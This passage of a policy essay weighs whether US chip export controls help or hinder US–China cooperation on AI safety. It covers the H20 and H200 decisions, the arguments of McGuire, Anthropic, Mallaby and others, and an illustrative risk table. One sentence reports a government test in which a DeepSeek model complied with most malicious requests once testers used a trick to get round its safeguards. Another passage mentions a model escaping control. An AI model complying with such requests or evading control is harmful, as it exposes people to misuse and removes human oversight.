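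Speeches and voluntary commitments are easy to make, however. In a later article for AI Frontiers, in 2025, the Carnegie researchers judged that CnAISDA and the wider Chinese safety community had so far taken little substantive action on global-scale risks. Beijing could keep making speeches whatever Washington did about chips, but still refuse to share sensitive results because of the controls.

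### What China did when Washington loosened chip sales

Washington has eased its controls on chip sales to China twice, which gives a partial test. The first time, in July 2025, the Trump administration said it would license Nvidia's H20 chip. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it and questioned Nvidia about alleged back doors. The two governments held no official talks on AI for another 14 months.

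The H200 was a bigger concession, and Beijing was again slow to take it up. Officials did not tell companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some until July 2026, about six months after Washington began to consider licences. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The American licences reportedly covered some 750,000. On these figures, Beijing would let in little more than a quarter of what Washington would allow, so China's own limits were then restricting H200 imports more than the American ones were.

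The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China. This gave the companies computing power abroad while protecting the home market for Chinese chipmakers. Analysts cited by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought Beijing wanted to temporarily ease a shortage of computing power for training but remained committed to self-sufficiency.

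That commitment predates the chip controls. Graylin and colleagues recount that in 2018, weeks after Washington imposed sanctions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, Xi told leading scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies. A government that believes this will probably treat a new offer of American chips as temporary. It has little reason to make concessions on safety in return, especially after the American reversals over the H20.

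The order of events in 2026 also suggests that Beijing did not agree to talks in order to get the chips. It agreed to the AI dialogue in May, two months before it told companies they could buy the H200. Washington's permission to sell the chips could still have mattered as a sign of goodwill, which would fit the scholars' emphasis on trust. This test of eased controls may already be over, because Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November and, Reuters reports, did not say whether the halt was permanent.

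Two cases cannot settle much. Suppose the chance that official AI talks take place within a year of a loosening is 50 per cent if chip policy makes no difference, and 75 per cent if it does. Talks took place within a year of the H200 decision but not of the H20 decision. One success in two has a 50 per cent chance on the first assumption and a 37.5 per cent chance on the second, so the record is weak evidence against the scholars' view. If the limit is 18 months instead and the assumed chances stay the same, both cases count as successes. That result has a 25 per cent chance on the first assumption and a 56 per cent chance on the second, which favours the scholars' view by more than two to one. But this counts one meeting, held in New York in September 2026, as a result of both decisions.

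The two decisions were also poor examples of what the scholars have in mind. Washington took a cut of the sales, so both decisions looked more like business deals than gestures of trust. The Entity List and the ban on more advanced chips stayed in place. The tariff truce and the alarm over new models may have affected the talks more than the chip decisions did.

A better test would be an easing that Washington promised to keep for several years, with no fee attached. Researchers could then check whether Chinese institutes handed over test results they had previously refused to share. Even that would take a year or two to show anything, and Congress is considering bills that would make such a promise harder to give.

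## Western responses: more pressure, separate tracks or a trade

Western specialists on AI and China disagree mostly about whether to link chip controls to cooperation on AI safety. Some want Washington to tighten chip controls until Beijing has a reason to accept limits on AI. Others want the two governments to keep chips out of their safety talks. A few would let China have more chips in return for a safety agreement.

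### Pressure first

Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, makes the fullest case for pressure. McGuire led US policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, and had earlier been the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He wrote the article for the Council on Foreign Relations shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026. His argument has four steps:

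1. The Chinese government worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists using AI.
2. It therefore treats safety talks as a way to get technology, and would not accept or keep an agreement that stopped it from catching up.
3. If the American lead were wide and growing, China would gain from even modest limits on American AI, and would fear punishment for breaking its own promises.
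4. Tighter export controls can widen the lead enough to bring this about.

McGuire recommends talks that cover only safety, together with a "maximum pressure" campaign to close every gap in the controls. He rejects loosening the controls in the hope that China behaves well. He also rejects waiting for a disaster frightening enough to change Beijing's priorities, as the Cuban Missile Crisis changed those of Washington and Moscow.

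He puts China eight months behind and thinks much tighter controls could make that 18 or 24 months. If American companies then stopped for six months to test a dangerous model, they would still be at least a year ahead, whereas today they would be left with two months. But the companies would have to choose to stop, because export controls on China do not require them to.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published while Trump was in Beijing, takes a similar position. The company wants the US to have a lead of 12 to 24 months and says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts. It expects these talks to go "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", partly because the lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance.

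Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. It cites a test by CAISI, the American government's testing centre, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. If that gap is typical, slowing Chinese developers could reduce risk without any agreement. An older newsletter piece, *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, also says in its subtitle that chip restrictions may make an AI disaster less likely.

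### Whether a longer lead would produce a better deal

Much of McGuire's evidence about Chinese motives comes from the 2024 meeting in Geneva. By his account, the Americans sent technical experts to describe shared risks and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the delegations were mismatched, which let the discussion drift into politics and trade. If they are right, better-matched delegations might have kept the discussion on shared risks. Beijing has since agreed to a channel for AI incidents, and neither government's published account mentions a concession on chips in return. This is only weak evidence against McGuire, because he was predicting trouble over agreements that limit Chinese AI, and the channel does not limit it.

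The Cold War partly supports his third step. He points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and then reached two agreements within nine months. The United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union at the time, so a large lead did not prevent a deal. But in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. The first treaty limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviets had largely caught up.

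McGuire also writes that an agreement reached now would be impossible to verify, yet he expects China to keep a later one because superior American models would help Washington catch violations. These views are hard to reconcile unless AI makes inspection much easier. Even then, only Washington could check, and China would have to trust that the United States was complying.

A government in that position might sign, or it might do something reckless. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio worries that nuclear-armed authoritarian states that fear losing the race to superintelligence would do anything to avoid it. He sees treaties as a way to reassure them. McGuire wants China to be afraid of falling behind before it negotiates, so his strategy would first create the situation Bengio wants to prevent.

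Washington might also lose interest in a deal. McGuire expects China to bargain for modest limits on American AI, but the US government would have less reason to grant them if it had a two-year lead. Trump had already said before the September talks, when the US lead was perhaps eight months, that he wanted to leave AI as it was.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead is necessarily safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a mathematical model of AI races in which extra teams always make things worse at low levels of capability, but can help at higher levels if each team keeps its progress private. That result concerns the number of teams, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the distance between two of them. More relevant to the Chinese argument, Ding writes that intensified chip controls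 "will undermine cooperation", especially if chips turn out to be useful for verifying agreements. He allows that the controls may still be justified, but wants their supporters to admit that they harm cooperation.

The analyst Paul Triolo wrote in a post quoted by Domino Theory that Anthropic's public portrayal of Chinese progress as the product of theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition will "make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further in January, saying that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). A government could tighten its chip rules without such language, so some of the damage Triolo expects could be avoided.

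Two of the Chinese scholars have published views that conflict with the pressure strategy. In September, Xiao Qian asked both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Continual tightening would make that difficult. According to Domino Theory, McGuire also told Politico that a lead would let the United States work out the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. Cai Cuihong has said that China would not accept a passive role in a system designed by the United States alone. Neither Xiao nor Cai says what China would do if it were two years behind, as McGuire hopes it will be.

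### Concessions inside a treaty and costs already paid

Supporters of the controls make two further arguments about bargaining. One is that a country should not give up its main advantage before negotiations start, just as states are not expected to destroy weapons as a goodwill gesture before agreeing an arms treaty. The other is that if China already had as much computing power as the United States, it would have less reason to agree to stop racing, because its prospects in a race would be good.

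This is a good argument against lifting the controls for nothing, but a weaker one for using them to improve safety, because someone in Washington has to want to use them that way. Neither Biden nor Trump presented the chip rules as something to exchange for a joint slowdown. McGuire wants export controls kept off the agenda altogether, so in his plan China could not win their removal by cooperating, and the leverage would have to come from China's fear of American AI. A promise to relax the controls gives Beijing something to gain from an agreement. Fear also gives it a reason to sign, but may lead it to spend more on catching up as well.

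The other argument for keeping the chip restrictions is that they have already damaged relations. The United States has restricted chips since 2022, and on this view China would still distrust it if the restrictions ended, so lifting them would give up the advantage without restoring trust. Opponents reply that trust can partly recover, and the two countries' history supports them. The United States and China fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, yet in 2000 the United States agreed to grant China permanent normal trade relations.

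If the damage from existing rules is already done, that is a reason to keep them, but it does not justify the new rules McGuire and Anthropic are asking for, each of which may do more damage. They could point out that Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect, which suggests that one more rule may do little further damage.

### Keeping chips and safety apart

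MacCarthy and Schonander accept that many people in Washington want tighter controls, and do not ask them to stop. They want the safety dialogue to be a regular exchange among specialists, in which neither government does anything because the other has promised something in return. The specialists would begin with a short list of technical problems:

- cyberattacks
- help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
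- unreliable systems that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure

They would compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping them inside secure environments. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda. Access is a current issue because Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

MacCarthy and Schonander's example is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. In their view, each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control of these weapons, and diplomats negotiated only when and where to say so. An understanding of this kind needs little trust because neither side gives anything up. It also achieves less than a treaty, since each government only confirms what it already intended to do.

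As part of their proposal, MacCarthy and Schonander also say Washington should not use safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do, for example by pressing China to give up open-source releases. Beijing would see this as a way to restrain Chinese competitiveness. A clear American promise not to do this might also ease Cai's similar worry.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risk for its own security, and the two would exchange warnings and methods that help both reduce it further. RAND objects that safety techniques can also make a rival's AI more capable. Sheehan treats this as a matter of degree. If a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even an adversary to have it. Nobody can measure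 either effect that precisely, but officials could still ask which is larger before they share a technique.

Sheehan considers trust between the two powers "both unrealistic and unnecessary". He wants each side to gain confidence in how well the other understands the technology and its risks. If Chinese officials say they test for a certain danger, American specialists can ask how, and the answers usually show whether anyone has thought about it seriously. Chip controls could make Chinese officials less willing to let their specialists explain what they know, even though the controls do not change that knowledge.

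He argues that China should not be able to offer more safety work in exchange for looser chip controls, because a government that does safety work as a half-hearted concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials want only such a trade, he writes, "we should walk away".

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS also favours separating the two subjects. On 19 May 2026, the day Beijing confirmed the new dialogue, he told the news agency AFP that the AI talks might have a better atmosphere if the two governments discussed high-end chip exports and other difficult issues in separate meetings. Malay Mail carried the interview.

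Sun, a scholar at the same centre as Fu Ying and Xiao, wants the same agenda for the safety talks as the American who proposes maximum pressure. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the Chinese argument, that safety cooperation cannot progress until Washington eases the controls. If that were true, moving chips to separate talks would achieve nothing. Sun's remark does fit a weaker claim, that disputes over chips spoil the mood of safety talks. The remark is one cautious sentence to a reporter, but the list of topics that an account linked to Chinese state television published in September also left out chips.

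Sun and McGuire agree on less than they appear to. Sun assumes that the two governments will discuss chips somewhere, while McGuire proposes no such talks and wants the controls tightened in the meantime. A Chinese official could accept Sun's version as a fair division of labour but reject McGuire's as a way of silencing China's complaint.

Separation would also be hard to carry out. Since September the same officials have handled both tariffs and AI accidents. Some safety proposals involve chips directly, such as using them to verify a limit on large training runs. MacCarthy and Schonander expect red lines and limits on releases to become possible only after gradual confidence-building "restores a minimum level of trust". New export controls could slow that process even if nobody mentioned them in the meetings.

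### Chips in exchange for safety

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in a 2023 essay. He changed his mind after DeepSeek's success and an eight-day book tour of China in early 2026. He had about 30 conversations about AI on the tour, and people kept raising safety before he did, although friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect no interest in it. His Chinese translator warned him that the safety discussion was confined to an elite and that few in the Communist Party wanted to do anything except accelerate.

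In May, Mallaby told The Wire China that if a safety agreement needed the "sweetener" of looser chip controls, this would be "a trade worth considering". He would not lift them unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin with the controls still in force.

In return, he wants both governments to review powerful models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and to bar developers from publishing the weights of the most dangerous ones. Other countries would have to follow because they all depend on American or Chinese technology. Mallaby mainly fears that criminals and terrorists will download a model as good at hacking as Mythos, and no American rule can prevent this if a Chinese company publishes one.

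Such a trade makes sense if the controls hurt China more than they help the United States. Mallaby thinks they do. He calls them "an act of aggression" that deeply disrupted some of China's most important companies, yet he believes they have left China only about six months behind. McGuire, debating him on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, said the controls "get more punishing over time" because each new generation of models needs more chips. He also feared that China, with more energy and data, could overtake the United States if it had equal access to chips.

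The two also argued about whether a bargain had been possible in 2022. Mallaby suggested that Washington had to choose between depriving China of chips and recruiting it to keep AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire said officials had considered joint management and found it "profoundly more risky" than a large American lead. The officials did not expect China to cooperate in good faith, because it sees arms control as a tool the Americans used to defeat the Soviet Union. Washington chose the controls without testing this expectation, so neither Mallaby nor McGuire can show how China would have responded.

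*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published by Chatham House in April 2026, concludes that hardware controls alone cannot hold back Chinese AI. It recommends adding limits, coordinated with allies, on who can use frontier models through the cloud and what they can ask the models to do. Despite its title, the article neither proposes nor rejects a safety pact with China.

The article still matters for the timing of a trade. If better algorithms are making chips less of an obstacle, the controls are losing value and Washington should trade them away soon, while China still wants them gone. If McGuire is right that the controls hurt China more each year, Washington can expect better terms by waiting.

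Other objections don't depend on how valuable the controls are. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School told Mallaby that a nuclear weapon is easy to tell apart from a power station, whereas the same AI model can do both harmless and harmful work, so negotiators would struggle to define what a treaty forbids. Washington might also make concessions for something China would do anyway. The head of one Chinese company told Mallaby that he was unsure how much longer it could publish its models' weights, and in October Beijing proposed its own limits on exporting the largest models. Mallaby replies that China might restrict a dangerous model at home and still let foreigners download it.

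Beijing has been slow to let companies buy the H200, which suggests that it might not concede much in exchange for more chips. Congress could also prevent the trade, since a bill in the defence package would ban sales of better chips for at least 18 months.

A chip sale is also hard to undo. If China broke its side of the bargain, Washington could stop further sales but not recover the chips already delivered. Renting out computing power is easier to reverse. McGuire said in the podcast that a provider could shut off a Chinese developer working on an American cloud at any time, though he admitted that it can be hard to know which customers are Chinese. A trade that began with rented computing power would therefore be less risky for Washington but, for the same reason, less attractive to Beijing. The November rule on remote access also moved American policy away from such a trade.

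*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a different exchange. The existing network of AI safety institutes would admit China and judge which models are safe. Governments would enforce its judgements by controlling computing power "on equal terms". Chip controls would remain, but Washington would no longer impose them alone, and they would bind American companies too. This arrangement answers the Chinese complaint about containment better than extra chip sales would. It would also require Washington to let an international body interfere with American developers, and Trump opposed global rules on AI as recently as November.

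### Western scientists in the joint dialogues

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first IDAIS meeting with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Both oppose an AI race, but neither has clearly joined the Chinese scholars in arguing that chip export controls prevent safety cooperation.

In a 2024 essay for the Aspen Strategy Group, Bengio warns that racing to reach human-level AI before an adversary could greatly increase the risks of losing control of it and of concentrating power. He takes no position there on export controls, but he notes that a few companies dominate the supply of AI hardware and that these bottlenecks could help governments verify a treaty. The US government uses the same bottlenecks to restrict China, and they will be less useful for verification if China responds by building a separate chip industry.

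In a Bloomberg interview excerpted by CEOInterviews, Bengio says that "the US has to sit down with China" and that companies should test for dangers such as cyberattacks. He thinks China has even more reason to want this because the leading models are American. This resembles McGuire's claim that being behind makes a country more interested in limits, although Bengio doesn't use it to argue for widening the US lead.

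Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came closer to the Chinese position in January 2025, just after the Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule. Liu and Yang (2025), in *AI expert*, report his warning that further American export bans on AI chips could be dangerous for the industry. They paraphrase him in two sentences, in a Chinese state-run newspaper. In Shanghai that July, he said that people could focus more on safety if they could reduce the "arms race mentality", according to Jin (2025), in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*. Jin's article does not mention chips.

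In *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, an episode of the podcast The Trajectory, Russell compared the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma. He called for red lines that governments can enforce, and suggested that countries agree on basic principles before tackling harder problems. Trust alone does not prevent cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, so whether chip controls help or hinder enforcement would matter more than the damage they do to trust.

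Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who joined Xue Lan and Zeng Yi at the Capitol event in April, has attacked the broader strategy behind the controls. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls the plan to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. A government could share his objection to racing and still refuse to sell China advanced chips. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, wrote *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) to help the US Senate carry out its AI plans, and the document includes a chapter on the security of computing power and export controls.

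### How much risk the delay would have to remove

Everyone in this dispute takes a position, usually unstated, on the scholars' fourth premise, which is that the safety lost through the controls outweighs the time the controls gain. A simple model, in which all the numbers are invented, illustrates what has to be true for that premise to hold.

Suppose that cooperation would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 30 per cent, and that it has a 50 per cent chance of happening without export controls and a 30 per cent chance with them. If the risk with neither cooperation nor controls is set at 1, the expected risk is 0.85 without controls (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) and 0.91 with them (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), before counting any benefit from slowing China down. The controls would reduce the overall risk, despite making cooperation less likely, if the delay removed more than about 6.6 per cent of that 0.91.

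The result depends heavily on how the controls affect the chance of cooperation:

| Illustrative assumption about the controls | Chance of cooperation with controls | Expected risk before any gain from delay | Cut in risk needed from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| They make cooperation impossible | 0% | 1.00 | 15% |
| They do serious damage | 30% | 0.91 | 6.6% |
| They are a minor irritant | 45% | 0.865 | 1.7% |
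| Separate talks remove the damage | 50% | 0.85 | None |
| Pressure makes China more willing | 60% | 0.82 | None |

If McGuire is right that pressure eventually makes China more willing, the controls are worth having in the last case even if they gain no useful time. That would hold even if they raised risk in some other way by up to about 3.7 per cent, for example by making a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, more dangerous.

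But McGuire expects the better deal to come later. Suppose the controls lower the chance of cooperation to 30 per cent for the next few years and raise it to 60 per cent after that. If half the risk falls in each period, expected risk is 0.865, and delay must remove 1.7 per cent of it for the controls to break even. If three quarters of the risk comes early, delay must remove about 4.2 per cent. A later deal helps less if the danger comes soon, although people who expect powerful AI soon are often the ones who recommend pressure.

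The break-even figure also depends on how much cooperation would reduce risk. In the case of serious damage, it falls from 6.6 to about 2.1 per cent if cooperation would cut risk by only 10 per cent, and rises to about 14.6 per cent if cooperation would cut risk by 60 per cent. So far the two governments have agreed on an incident channel but have not published its rules. Someone who expects little more than that would use a low estimate of the risk reduction.

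A trade needs a different comparison, because Washington would give up the delay the controls cause in return for better odds of cooperation. Suppose the trade raises those odds to 70 per cent, while separate talks with the controls in place keep them at 50 per cent. Expected risk would be 0.79 with the trade and 0.85 with the controls, before counting any reduction from the delay. The trade is therefore better only if the delay would cut that 0.85 by less than about 7 per cent.

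The model treats cooperation as all or nothing, and assumes that delay is equally useful whether or not the two countries cooperate. It also leaves out what delay would achieve, and the evidence on that conflicts. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's best AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

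Those figures are for chips, and the gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the model gap narrowed during three years of tightening, and that the controls may have helped to narrow it by forcing Chinese companies to become more efficient. The paper doesn't show what would have happened without the controls. McGuire and Anthropic attribute much of the narrowing to smuggled chips, rented computing power and distillation.

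The value of each month also depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the H200 sales by arguing that AI progress had plateaued, a claim that the models of 2026 have made outdated. Ding's version of the argument is more durable. He thinks new technologies take decades to spread through economies and armies, which gives China time to build its own chip industry before AI has much effect on the balance of power. That reasoning applies better to military and economic strength than to catastrophic risk, because a single model that escapes control or helps someone make a pathogen could do great harm before most companies had adopted it.

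Part of the dispute about delay may soon be easier to judge. When McGuire spoke to Mallaby in the spring, a Chinese company could legally train its models entirely on American cloud computers. The November rule was meant to close much of that loophole. If officials enforce the rule and chips matter as much as McGuire believes, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027.
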